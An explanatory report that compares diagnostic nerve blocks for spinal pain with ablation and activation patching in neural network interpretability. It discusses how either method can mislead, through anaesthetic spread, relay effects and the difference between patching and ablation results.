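# Diagnostic nerve blocks and ablation in neural networks: how switching off one part locates a cause, and how spread misleads

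## Locating a cause by switching a part off, in the clinic and in a network

In a diagnostic nerve block, a clinician injects local anaesthetic at one nerve to see whether a symptom stops while the nerve is numb. Pain physicians use it mostly on the spine, where many small structures can cause similar pain. In neural network research, ablation means removing one part's contribution while the network runs. The researcher overwrites the numbers the part produced and observes the effect on the output. Ablation is a method in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

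In both a diagnostic nerve block and an ablation, an observer suspects that one part of a complicated system is the cause, cannot confirm this by inspection, and so temporarily switches that part off. Both procedures can mislead, and anaesthetic spreading to a neighbouring nerve is a useful example for understanding how. The comparison is this report's own and should not be attributed to the papers cited on either subject.

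### Why scans and examination fall short

Low back pain can come from the discs between the vertebrae, the muscles and ligaments, the sacroiliac joints where the spine meets the pelvis, or the facet joints, which are small paired joints at the back of the spine. Van Oosterwyck, Vander Cruyssen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Lumbar Facet Joint Disease* that 27 to 40 per cent of patients with low back pain have facet joint pain. These patients are hard to identify. CT scans show worn facet joints in a great many people, but the wear is only weakly related to pain, and MRI shows the same sort of degeneration in people who have no pain. Kim, Concannon and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Diagnostic Injections in Spinal Disorders* that other patients have spinal pain with nothing on the scan to explain it.

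Kim and colleagues review the mixed record of hands-on examination. A set of signs known as Revel's criteria predicted facet joint pain well at first but failed in later studies. A systematic review of 129 combinations of history and examination findings found no conclusive evidence that they were accurate. The most encouraging figures come from a 2018 meta-analysis of seven studies and 463 patients, in which tests for instability between vertebrae identified 74 per cent of true cases (a sensitivity of 0.74) and correctly ruled out 91 per cent of non-cases (a specificity of 0.91). The researchers acknowledged that this result depended on the examiner's skill.

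Asking where it hurts doesn't help much either. Pain from one of the lower facet joints can be felt in the buttock, groin or thigh, and its neighbours refer pain to much of the same area. Van Oosterwyck and colleagues compare this area to the one covered by cycling shorts.

*Evidence-Based Invasive Treatment of Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain*, a 2017 fact sheet from the International Association for the Study of Pain, describes the rationale for diagnostic nerve blocks as simple: if a structure is the source of pain, numbing its nerve supply should relieve the pain for a time. It adds that only blocks of the nerves to the facet joints have been rigorously validated, which makes them a good choice for the main clinical example.

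### The nerves of the lower back

The lumbar vertebrae are labeled L1 to L5 from top to bottom. At each level, nerve roots from the spinal cord join to form a spinal nerve, which leaves the spine through an opening between two vertebrae called the intervertebral foramen. An injection there is called a selective nerve root block, and physicians use it for pain that runs into a limb.

The spinal nerve divides just outside the foramen. Its front division, the ventral ramus, serves the trunk and the leg. Its back division, the dorsal ramus, gives off medial, intermediate and lateral branches (Jung, Choi and Lee, 2026, *Psoas Compartment Block Versus Medial Branch Block for Low Back Pain*). The medial branch carries pain from the facet joints. It also supplies the multifidus (a deep back muscle), a ligament and the covering of the nearby bone. The lateral branches run outward through the muscle,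 and some continue to the skin of the buttock as the cluneal nerves, which can themselves be a source of pain.

A medial branch block is a diagnostic injection that numbs the medial branches serving one facet joint. Two branches serve each joint, and the physician has to numb both. For the joint between L4 and L5, these are the medial branches of L3 and L4. Each branch also helps serve a neighboring joint, so even a perfect injection numbs one of the two nerves to the joint above and one of the two to the joint below. The pattern changes at the bottom of the spine, where the target is the L5 dorsal ramus itself.

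The medial branch is a practical target because its position is fixed. It crosses the bone in a groove where two bony projections meet, the superior articular process (which forms half of the facet joint) and the transverse process (which sticks out sideways), and a small ligament holds it there. The nerve doesn't show on an X-ray, so a physician can aim at the bone instead.

### What the anaesthetic does

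A nerve fibre signals with action potentials, brief electrical pulses that travel along its membrane. Each pulse depends on sodium ions flowing into the fibre through channels that open when the voltage across the membrane changes. These voltage-gated sodium channels are the main target of local anaesthetics, according to *Sodium Channels and Local Anesthetics* (Körner, Albani and colleagues, 2022). While the drug blocks enough of them, pulses can't start in or pass through the treated part of the fibre. The joint at the far end may be as inflamed as before, but its signals stop at the injection site.

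The effect is reversible. *Metabolic N-Dealkylation and N-Oxidation as Elucidators of the Role of Alkylamino Moieties* explains that prilocaine, for example, binds to the inner surface of the channel, and conduction returns once the drug diffuses away from the cell. The duration depends on the drug. In *Prolonged response following anesthetic-only medial branch blocks*, Sherwood, Min and colleagues (2026) give an expected 90 minutes to 3 hours for lidocaine and 4 to 8 hours for bupivacaine, but warn that medial branch blocks may wear off sooner. However, Levin (2022), in *Yes but no*, discusses a study in which bupivacaine did not outlast lidocaine.

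Numbness also takes time to set in. In *Loss and Return of Sensation After Axillary Brachial Plexus Nerve Block*, a study of a much larger injection at the nerves of the arm, the mean onset with the drug mepivacaine was 12 to 17 minutes and the mean duration 245 to 271 minutes. So the patient has to test the pain after the numbness sets in, some minutes after the injection, and before it wears off some hours later.

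### One medial branch block, from needle to diary

Suppose the physician suspects the right L4–L5 facet joint. The patient first rates the pain of the moment from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable); say it is 7. The patient then lies face down with a pillow under the lower abdomen, which flattens the curve of the spine. The physician tilts the arm of the X-ray machine until the upper surface of the target vertebra is square to the beam, then swings it to one side until the groove comes into view. The needle goes in along the line of the beam. This is the set-up in *Lumbar Facet Joint Radiofrequency Ablation With a 3-Tined Cannula*. (Clinicians often say "radiofrequency ablation" for the heat treatment that destroys a nerve branch. Its other name, radiofrequency denervation, keeps "ablation" free for networks.)

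After inserting the needle, the physician checks its position on X-ray views from the front and the side. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) did the same on cadavers in *Evaluation of fluoroscopic-guided lumbar medial branch block*. The physician then injects a little contrast medium, a fluid that shows up on X-ray. Its first purpose is to reveal whether the needle tip has entered a blood vessel, which would carry the anaesthetic away before it could numb the nerve. Next, the physician injects the anaesthetic. In the 410 blocks that Sherwood and colleagues reviewed, the dose was 0.25 ml (about five drops) or 0.5 ml of lidocaine or bupivacaine per branch. The physician repeats these steps at the second branch.

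In its leaflet *Medial Branch Nerve Block of the Facet Joint*, Mayfield Clinic asks patients to do the things that normally hurt and to record their relief for five hours after the block. Resting would spoil the test, because a joint that hurts only when the patient bends would seem cured if they lay still.

Sherwood and colleagues worked out relief from the scores as

$$\text{relief} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{lowest score after}}{\text{score before}} \times 100\%$$

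and required at least 80 per cent, a threshold they took partly from insurers' rules. A fall from 7 to 1 gives 86 per cent and passes. A fall from 7 to 2 gives 71 per cent and fails, so one point on a subjective scale can decide the diagnosis. The formula is also a generous one, because it takes the lowest of up to three later scores. *Observations from the RESET clinical trial*, from a trial of nerve stimulation for back pain, has a stricter rule: the 80 per cent relief must last at least an hour. Other physicians accept 50 per cent, and by that standard both of these imaginary patients have facet joint pain. Those who pass become candidates for denervation, often after a second block to confirm the first.

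### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of parts that update it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, so the vector at the word "in" can come to hold information about the earlier word "Colosseum". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, passing the vector through simple units called neurons. Below, "component" means one attention head or one whole MLP layer.

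No component replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. At any one position, the vector that leaves the top of the stack is therefore a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum (\text{outputs of all heads}) + \sum (\text{outputs of all MLP layers})$$

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the sum includes the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. A last step rescales the total and converts it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

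An activation is any value the network computes during a run, such as the output of one head at one position. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights, set by training, stay the same. Ablation is reversible because it overwrites activations and leaves the weights alone, so the next run is normal.

Interpretability researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of components they propose is causally responsible for a behaviour, rather than a single component. Usage differs on how small the set must be. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically test whether a set of components is enough for the behaviour, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

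### One ablation and one patching run

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". A researcher might want to know whether a particular MLP layer helps produce that answer.

To read the result, the researcher needs a behaviour score, and a common choice is the difference between two logits, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Taking a difference cancels any change that raises or lowers both answers alike. It also has an exact meaning, since it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

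$$\text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{Rome})}{p(\text{Paris})}$$

The figures from here on are invented for illustration. In the normal run the difference is 5, which makes "Rome" about 148 times as probable as "Paris".

For the ablation, the researcher runs the same prompt again and overwrites the output of the chosen MLP layer. The crudest replacement is a row of zeros, which deletes that layer's term from the sum; another is the layer's average output over many texts. All the later layers then use the altered sum. Suppose the difference drops to 2. "Rome" is then only about 7 times as probable as "Paris", so the layer evidently mattered.

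As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the activations on this prompt hold many pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a place. Ablation can do damage by removing any of these, so the damage doesn't show which one mattered. Activation patching narrows the question by overwriting the activation with its value on another input that differs in a single respect. The procedure goes as follows, with "The Louvre is in" as the second prompt.

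1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the chosen layer's output. The difference in this run is, say, −4, since "Paris" is now the likelier answer.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but put the saved output in place of the layer's own.
3. Read the two logits and compare them with those of the unpatched runs.
4. Repeat for every other layer of interest.

The patched result usually falls somewhere between the two ordinary runs. If it is 1, then swapping this one output has moved the model 4 of the 9 units that separate "Rome" from "Paris":

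$$\frac{5 - 1}{5 - (-4)} \approx 0.44$$

Like the relief formula, this fraction divides a fall by the largest fall expected. The network version has the better-defined scale, because both of its ends are measured and neither depends on what someone means by a pain score of 7. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark, so any part of the layer's output that deals only with English or with sentence form should be much the same in both, and the swap leaves it largely unchanged. The researcher could test for language instead by patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

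Patching also works in the opposite direction, which is the standard workflow in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's survey. The researcher takes activations from the prompt that gives the right answer, inserts them into a run on an altered prompt, and checks whether the right answer returns. This tests whether the part is enough to restore the behaviour, while the Colosseum run above tests whether the behaviour needs the part. A nerve block can only test whether the part is needed. The closest clinical analogue to restoration is disc stimulation, in which the physician injects fluid into a disc to see whether the patient's usual pain appears. IASP considers the validity of that test uncertain.

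### The inference and its weak premise

Put side by side, the block and the ablation rest on the same argument:

1. The intervention silenced the part.
2. The intervention silenced nothing else.
3. The effect changed: the pain fell, or the model's answer shifted.
4. Therefore the effect depended on the part.

The observer sees only the third premise directly. But a pain score can also fall because the patient expects relief, so blocks need controls.

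The first can be checked. *Multidisciplinary strategies to treat painful mononeuropathies in the upper extremity* describes how, after a nerve block in the arm, numb skin in the area the nerve serves shows that the drug has worked. Jung and colleagues list no skin among the tissues served by the lumbar medial branch, so when blocking that nerve the physician has to rely on the needle's position and the path of the contrast medium. In a network, the researcher can easily check by reading back the overwritten value.

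Spread breaks the second premise. *Nerve block* (Kvarstein, 2010) includes this premise among its four conditions for a diagnostic block. The technique should block the sensory function of only the intended nerve, so that the relief can be attributed to that nerve. Suppose a patient's pain comes from a cluneal nerve and the facet joints are healthy. The physician places the needle correctly at the medial branch, but some of the anaesthetic runs along the bone and also numbs the lateral branch. The patient's diary shows 90 per cent relief for two hours, the same result a painful facet joint would have produced. Neither the needle's position nor the pain score reveals the error, so the physician goes on to destroy a medial branch that had nothing to do with the pain.

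Physicians guard against spread mainly by injecting very little. Jung and colleagues hold that 0.3 to 0.5 ml per nerve can numb the medial branch without reaching its neighbours. But Tran and colleagues injected less dye than that in cadavers and found it on the neighbouring branches after nearly every injection. If living tissue behaves the same way, the second premise is in doubt even for a block that follows the guidelines.

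A network has no fluid to leak, so overwriting initially changes only the values the researcher selects. The second premise can still fail, because a single activation may serve several purposes and overwriting it removes them all. Whether this counts as a kind of spread depends on whether "the part" means the head or MLP layer as a physical unit or the one function the researcher had in mind for it.

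The table pairs elements of the two procedures that serve the same purpose. The last row is the loosest match. Contrast medium shows where the fluid went, and the physician must infer what it numbed, whereas an off-target measurement detects changes in other behaviours without showing how the effect reached them.

| Role in the argument | Diagnostic block | Ablation or patching |
|---|---|---|
| Part under suspicion | Nerve | Component |
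| Measure of the effect | Pain score | Behaviour score, such as a logit difference |
| Means of silencing | Local anaesthetic | Replacement value |
| Check on what else changed | Contrast medium | Off-target measurement, such as performance on unrelated tasks |

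## What a positive result can show: a source, a relay or one of several routes

Even if every premise of the argument above holds, a positive diagnostic block shows only that the pain depended on the nerve. This is less than most people want from the test, because an effect can depend on a part in different ways.

After a positive result, the part that was switched off may be a source, where the effect begins; a relay, which passes on something another part produced; or one of several routes, each able to produce the effect without the others. The clinician or researcher should decide before the test which of these claims a positive result should support, because the claims need different tests and justify different next steps. For example, a surgeon who takes pressure off a nerve root needs the root to be the source of the pain, while a physician planning denervation needs only a relay,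 as long as no other route carries the pain.

The medial branch block is a test for a relay. The nerve is healthy, and the suspected source of pain is the joint at its far end. To conclude that the joint is the source, physicians must assume that nothing else the nerve serves is hurting. They defend this assumption by saying that no known disease of the multifidus muscle, which the nerve also serves, causes chronic back pain. The assumption may well be right, but the block can't confirm it.

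### Relief from numbing a healthy nerve

Sciatica is pain that runs down the leg, often because a disc or a bone spur presses on a nerve root in the lower spine. North and colleagues (1996) recruited 33 patients whose sciatica had a known spinal cause and gave each of them four 3 ml injections of bupivacaine in random order. One went to the diseased root where it leaves the spine, one to the sciatic nerve, one to a facet joint and one under the skin of the lower back. The patients rated their pain without knowing which injection they had just received.

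Beynon (2013), in a review for Britain's National Institute for Health Research, reports that all the patients had trouble at the L5 root or at S1, the next one down. In 52 per cent, scans showed that something was still pressing on the root. Surgeons had already relieved the pressure in the other 48 per cent, who nevertheless had sciatica. The patients rated their pain every 15 minutes for three hours. North and colleagues excluded anyone whose symptoms suggested damage to the sciatic nerve itself, so that nerve was probably healthy in everyone they tested.

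The L5 and S1 roots help to form the sciatic nerve, which runs through the buttock and down the leg. Pain signals travel up the leg, through the root and into the spinal cord. A pulse that starts in a diseased root can therefore reach the spinal cord without passing through the sciatic nerve, and numbing the nerve should not affect it.

Yet the sciatic block worked in most patients. With 50 per cent relief as the threshold, the root block was positive in 30 of the 33 patients and the sciatic block in 25, so at least 22 must have responded to both (30 + 25 − 33). If the sciatic injections count as non-cases, only 8 of 33 were correctly negative, a specificity of 24 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 41). North and colleagues reported a specificity of 24 to 36 per cent for the sciatic block.

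From the same counts, Beynon, Elwenspoek and colleagues (2019), in *The utility of diagnostic selective nerve root blocks*, derived a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a positive result occurs at the diseased site than at the control site:

$$\frac{30/33}{25/33} = 1.2$$

A physician who started with even odds that a root was the source would be only 55 per cent sure after a positive block.

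Yeom and colleagues, in another study that Beynon and colleagues reviewed, got a very different result. Their control injections went to neighbouring roots that looked normal on scans and caused no symptoms, and 50 of 58 were negative, a specificity of 86 per cent. A neighbouring root lies beside the painful pathway, whereas the sciatic nerve feeds straight into it, which could explain much of the difference. But Yeom and colleagues also injected 1 ml instead of 3 ml and required 70 per cent relief for a positive result, and either change would reduce false positives.

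In the sciatic experiment, a diagnosis of sciatic nerve disease would be wrong even if the block silenced only its target. The nerve in the buttock is far enough from the foramen that 3 ml is unlikely to spread to the root, and contrast medium would have shown the fluid at the intended site.

The error is only about the source of the pain. All 25 positive results correctly showed that numbing the sciatic nerve relieves it. Emergency physicians have taken an interest in this effect, and Goldsmith, Merz-Herrala and colleagues (2025) set out to test the sciatic block as a treatment for sciatica in *The Efficacy of Ultrasound-Guided Transgluteal Sciatic Nerve Blocks for Sciatic Radiculopathy Pain*.

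### Rival explanations for the relief

Some anaesthetic seeps into the blood from any injection site, and a small dose in the blood might dull pain everywhere. The injection under the skin controls for this, because it put the same amount of the same drug into the body. If the drug acted only through the bloodstream, the skin injection should have relieved as much pain as the sciatic block, but it relieved less. The control isn't perfect, since blood may take up the drug faster from some tissues than from others, but a purely bodywide effect looks unlikely.

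The skin injection also controls for some, but not all, of the effect of expectation. A sciatic block can numb and weaken the leg, and a patient who notices this may guess that this injection is the stronger one.

Misdiagnosis could explain part of the result, but hardly all of it. Beynon warns that a study of this design fails if symptoms and scans both point to the wrong place. That seems most likely in the roughly 16 patients whose pain had continued after surgery. But even if all 16 responded to the sciatic block and none had a diseased root, at least 9 of the 17 patients whose roots were still under pressure must have responded too.

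Signals from many nerves converge on the same neurons in the spinal cord, and the most plausible remaining explanation is that the pain depends on their total. In an example with invented numbers, pain begins when the input exceeds 8 units. The diseased root generates 6, and ordinary signals from the leg add 3. Blocking the sciatic nerve removes the 3, and the remaining 6 are too few to cause pain. Blocking the root removes both, since the leg's signals pass through it. In another patient the root might generate 9 units alone, and then only the root block would help. If this explanation is right, the root block should work in more patients than the sciatic block, and it did.

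The sciatic nerve could also be a true relay. A pulse that starts partway along a nerve fibre travels in both directions, so firing in the root could travel outward, inflame the tissues of the leg and increase the signals coming back. A sciatic block would interrupt this loop.

Evidence from other kinds of pain gives convergence some support. *Governing role of primary afferent drive in increased excitation* describes an experiment in which a small plastic tube fitted around the sciatic nerve of rats made neurons in the spinal cord overactive. Cutting the cord higher up, which removed any influence from the brain, did not calm these neurons, but numbing the injured nerve did. The overactivity therefore needed continuing signals from the nerve. Because the nerve was damaged, however, the experiment can't show that signals from a healthy nerve would be enough.

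Pain after a stroke is a clearer case because the damage is in the brain. *Development of repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for central poststroke pain* describes a study in which Haroutounian and colleagues injected lidocaine to block sensation from the painful limb in eight patients with this kind of pain. Half of them had relief within 30 minutes. The sample is very small, but if the result holds, a block in a limb can relieve pain caused by a brain injury.

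*Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain* (2014), by contrast, attributes much of amputees' phantom pain to firing in the dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of nerve cell bodies beside the spine. It suggests that injections into the stump or the nerve often fail because they don't reach the ganglion. By the same reasoning, firing in the root alone can't have sustained the pain of the 25 patients who responded to the sciatic block, so either signals from the leg were also needed or the root wasn't the source.

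These cases weaken a common clinical interpretation of nerve blocks. *Multidisciplinary strategies to treat painful mononeuropathies in the upper extremity* takes complete relief to suggest that abnormal firing in the nerve is the main cause, and pain that persists in a numb area to suggest that the brain or spinal cord is involved. The second inference is safer, because blocking a nerve that only relays the signal would also produce complete relief. The same clinicians report that their blocks predict who benefits from surgery, so the interpretation can be useful in practice even where the cause is uncertain.

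### A head that carries what other parts computed

The same mistake is possible in neural networks. Suppose that, in the earlier prompt "The Colosseum is in", an early MLP layer retrieves the city, Rome, at the word "Colosseum". A later attention head then copies this information to the word "in", where the model predicts the next word. Ablating the head removes the correct answer, and patching in the head's output from the Louvre prompt changes the answer to "Paris". Both tests are positive, even though the head stores no facts about landmarks and would copy whichever city the MLP layer supplied.

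Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found an example in Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model, when it added or subtracted clock times. Ablating a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other type of task was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. Restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage, and a simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads. Many researchers would take these results as proof that the head selects the operation.

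Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should have started adding. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it even more, by 1.338. The head evidently carried something broad about the prompt that the model needed for the task, but not the choice between adding and subtracting.

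Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five types of task, and found no head that cleanly carried an operation into a new prompt. The method recovered known transferable states in two other settings, so it can detect them, but it may not detect every such state in these heads. Untested heads may also behave differently.

A component's role as a relay may not be permanent either. *Beyond Importance* (2026) distinguishes components that transport content from those that only provide conditions the computation needs. It finds that the same component can change roles with the task, and concludes that the role also depends on which inputs supply the replacement activations and which output is measured. A label such as "the Rome head" should therefore come with a description of the test that produced it.

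### Separating the routes with path patching

To find out whether a head is a relay, a researcher has to trace what it receives. Ordinary patching is too imprecise for this, because overwriting a component's output changes the input to every later component that uses it. Path patching sends the new value only to chosen components, while the rest still receive the original.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total. Written out in full, the network computes

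$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. The researcher gives each appearance its own copy:

$$G(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = f_1(f_0(x_1) + x_2) + f_0(x_3) + x_4$$

With the same input in all four places, this is the original network. Changing only $x_1$ alters only what $f_1$ receives from $f_0$. If the output stays the same, $f_1$ doesn't use what it receives from $f_0$.

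Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ triples its input, the normal input is 1 and the replacement is 0. The normal output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Replacing the output of $f_0$ everywhere it is used, by setting both $x_1$ and $x_3$ to 0, gives 4, a drop of 8. Setting only $x_1$ to 0 gives 6, and setting only $x_3$ to 0 gives 10. So 6 of the 8 units pass through $f_1$ and 2 go directly to the output. Layers in a real network aren't linear, so the separate drops may not add up to the total.

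Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan", because "athan" followed "N" earlier. The usual explanation involves two heads. The previous-token head, which comes first, marks "athan" as preceded by "N". The induction head, which comes later, searches from the second "N" for a position with that mark and copies the token there. Ablating either head should damage the prediction, so ablation alone wouldn't reveal that the later head relies on the earlier one's mark.

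Their model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers, with one previous-token head and two induction heads. An attention head compares its query with the key at each position and copies values mainly from the positions that match best. Under the simple explanation, the keys depend only on the previous-token head, and the queries and values depend only on the token at their own position. The researchers removed every other path and measured how much of the induction heads' effect survived, on a scale where 0 per cent is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. The claims about keys, queries and values scored 53.3, 48.7 and 64.1 per cent when tested separately, and 28.2 per cent when tested together.

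The relay in the textbook account does exist, but much of what these heads do depends on information that arrives by other paths. Clinicians have no equivalent of this test, because a drug that stops conduction in a nerve stops it for every neuron the nerve feeds.

### AND and OR

Which parts a test can find also depends on how they combine. A behaviour might need two parts, A and B, in one network (A AND B), while either part is enough in another (A OR B). The researcher can ablate parts in a run where the behaviour works, or patch activations from that run into a run where A and B are both inactive and the behaviour fails.

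| Intervention | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives |
| Ablate A and B | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Patch in A | No change | Behaviour returns |
| Patch in A and B | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |

Ablating one part at a time shows which parts are necessary. It finds both parts of the AND network and neither part of the OR network. Patching one at a time shows which parts are sufficient, given everything else in the failing run, and the results reverse. A researcher with only one of the methods could therefore conclude that A is irrelevant when it is half of the mechanism. (An ablation can also come up empty because later parts compensate, a separate problem known as self-repair.)

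In the invented sciatica example, the two inputs combine like a logical AND. The pain requires both the root's 6 units and the leg's 3, so blocking either stops it. Two painful facet joints are closer to an OR, because each can hurt without the other. Numbing one may leave enough pain for the test to come back negative, even though that joint is a real source.

Testing parts together resolves the ambiguity, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 156 components, which make 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three. Quirke limited the number of tests by ranking the heads individually, then testing all 31 combinations of the top five. This shortcut can miss heads that back each other up, because they may look unimportant on their own and never reach the top five.

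### When patching and ablation disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, turns the disagreement into a theorem. The network in it makes a yes-or-no decision from the sign of a score, and the score is a sum of contributions:

$$s(x) = b(x) + c_1(x) + c_2(x) + \dots + c_n(x)$$

Here $c_i(x)$ is what part $i$ adds on input $x$, and $b(x)$ is everything else. Take two inputs that the network treats in opposite ways, a donor with a positive score and a receiver with a negative one. Patching part $i$ from the donor into the receiver changes the receiver's score by

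$$c_i(\text{donor}) - c_i(\text{receiver})$$

whereas ablating the part changes it by

$$-c_i(\text{receiver})$$

Patching measures how much a part's contribution differs between two inputs, while ablation measures the size of its contribution on one input. A large effect under one method therefore doesn't imply a large effect under the other.

Khemais proves the point with a matched pair that works for any number of parts from two upwards. With three parts, let $b$ be 0.5 on both inputs. Each part contributes 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, so the donor scores 3.5 and the receiver −1. The interventions on the receiver then give these results:

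- Patching any one part adds 1.5. The score becomes 0.5 and the decision flips.
- Ablating any one part adds 0.5. The score becomes −0.5 and the decision stands.
- Ablating all three adds 1.5, and the decision flips.

Patching any one part is enough to flip the decision, but no single part is needed to maintain it. The other parts' contributions never change, so the network has not repaired itself.

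Conversely, ablation can flip a decision when patching has no effect. Suppose a part contributes −2 on both inputs and the receiver again scores −1. Patching changes nothing because the two values are the same. Ablation removes the −2, which raises the score to 1 and flips the decision. A part that detects only that both prompts are in English might behave like this.

In the theorem, ablation means deleting part of the network's weights. Khemais also proves that, for a single component, this gives exactly the same result as making the equivalent change to its activation during the run, so the conclusion applies to ordinary ablation with zeros. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, while patching replaces it with the donor's value, and their formulas differ only because of this.

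The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the parts add up without affecting one another. In a transformer, ablating a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais measured these interactions in 39 ablations of small trained transformers and found that the larger the interactions were, the worse the additive model predicted the result (a rank correlation of −0.83).

This mismatch occurs in a trained network. Khemais trained small transformers to look up a value in a list of pairs. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the next token was the key itself or a coded version that the network had to decode first. In one of these networks, patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two kinds of prompt flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases. After Khemais ablated the weights feeding the same site, the network still answered 57 per cent of the receiver prompts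 correctly. The patching result suggests that the layer switches between the two ways of reading the token, but the ablation result suggests that the network can answer most of the prompts without it. In nearly all the wrong answers, the network had treated the coded token as the key itself, so the ablation had removed the decoding and left the lookup intact.

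## How anaesthetic reaches neighbouring nerves, and how to check

The sciatic block relieved pain even though the anaesthetic probably stayed where the physicians put it. In other cases, the anaesthetic can spread to neighbouring nerves. To learn how often this happens, anatomists have injected dye into cadavers and dissected them, and physicians have used X-rays and CT to follow contrast medium through living tissue.

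### What decides where the fluid goes

Injected fluid spreads much farther than its volume suggests. Wahezi, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Currently recommended TON injectate volumes concomitantly block the GON*, injected dye in five cadavers at the third occipital nerve (TON), a nerve at the top of the neck that is a possible source of headache. The dye covered an average vertical distance of 2.02 cm after 0.3 ml and 3.26 cm after 0.5 ml. If the fluid had collected in a ball around the needle tip, it would have been about 8 mm across for the smaller volume and 10 mm for the larger. The greater occipital nerve (GON), another possible source of headache, leaves the spine 1.81 cm away. The smaller volume coated both nerves in 60 per cent of injections, and the larger volume coated both every time. The researchers guided the needle by landmarks, touch and partial dissection, so the exact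 distances may not hold for an X-ray-guided injection in a patient.

The larger injections contained 67 per cent more fluid and reached 61 per cent farther. If the dye had spread as a ball, it would have reached only about 19 per cent farther, so it probably ran along narrow channels. Thin layers of loose tissue separate muscles, ligaments and bone, and these tissue planes open easily under pressure, so fluid can travel a long way along them. *Potential S1 Nerve Root Blocks Associated with Sacroiliac Joint Injections* describes patients in whom contrast medium injected into the sacroiliac joint ran under the ligament behind the joint and into the opening for the S1 nerve root. Anaesthetic injected to test the joint could have numbed the root as well.

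Moving the needle a few millimetres can change which tissue plane the fluid enters. *Specificity of lumbar medial branch and L5 dorsal ramus blocks* (Dreyfuss, Schwarzer and colleagues, 1997) compared two needle positions for the medial branch block in healthy volunteers. From the upper position, some of the contrast medium ran forward into the intervertebral foramen or the epidural space, the fat-filled space around the sac of nerve roots in the spinal canal. This happened very rarely from a position lower on the transverse process.

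Differences in anatomy also affect how an injection spreads. *Influence of needle tip position on injectate spread* (2007) reviewed X-rays from 406 patients who had received epidural steroid injections. In patients who had had spinal surgery, the injected fluid was more likely to stop within one vertebral level, perhaps because scar tissue blocked it. The flow also varied considerably between injections in the same patient. A physician therefore can't rely on the pattern from a patient's previous injection, or on the average pattern in cadavers, to predict where the next injection will spread.

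### Measurements at the medial branch

In an early X-ray study of 16 patients with neck pain after car accidents, physicians injected 0.5 ml of anaesthetic at each medial branch and then 0.5 ml of contrast medium. Across 25 injections, the contrast always covered the target nerve and never reached the neighbouring medial branches or the ventral ramus.

Dreyfuss and colleagues similarly concluded that a nerve block in the lower back affects only its target when done with the right technique. Nerves are invisible on X-rays, so they first exposed the nerves in cadavers, placed needles on them and took X-rays to see where the nerves lie relative to the bone. They then injected contrast into the volunteers at different speeds and in both needle positions, and examined them with X-rays and CT. The contrast covered the target nerve every time.

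That conclusion depends on using the right technique. Tran and colleagues report that 16 per cent of the 0.5 ml contrast injections in the volunteers reached the epidural space or the foramen. Such spread should be less common when a physician always uses the lower position, and more common when the injections drift upward.

Wahezi, Alexeev and colleagues then tested whether less fluid would help. In *Lumbar Medial Branch Block Volume-Dependent Dispersion Patterns* (2018), they injected 0.25 ml of dyed contrast on the left and 0.5 ml on the right of six cadavers, then scanned and dissected them. Both volumes covered the medial branches, but the smaller one stayed close to the target, in the deep and middle layers of muscle, while the larger one consistently spread backwards to the surface muscles and to the far ends of nerve branches from other levels. *Cervical Medial Branch Block Volume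 Dependent Dispersion Patterns* describes the same experiment in the necks of six cadavers, with the same outcome.

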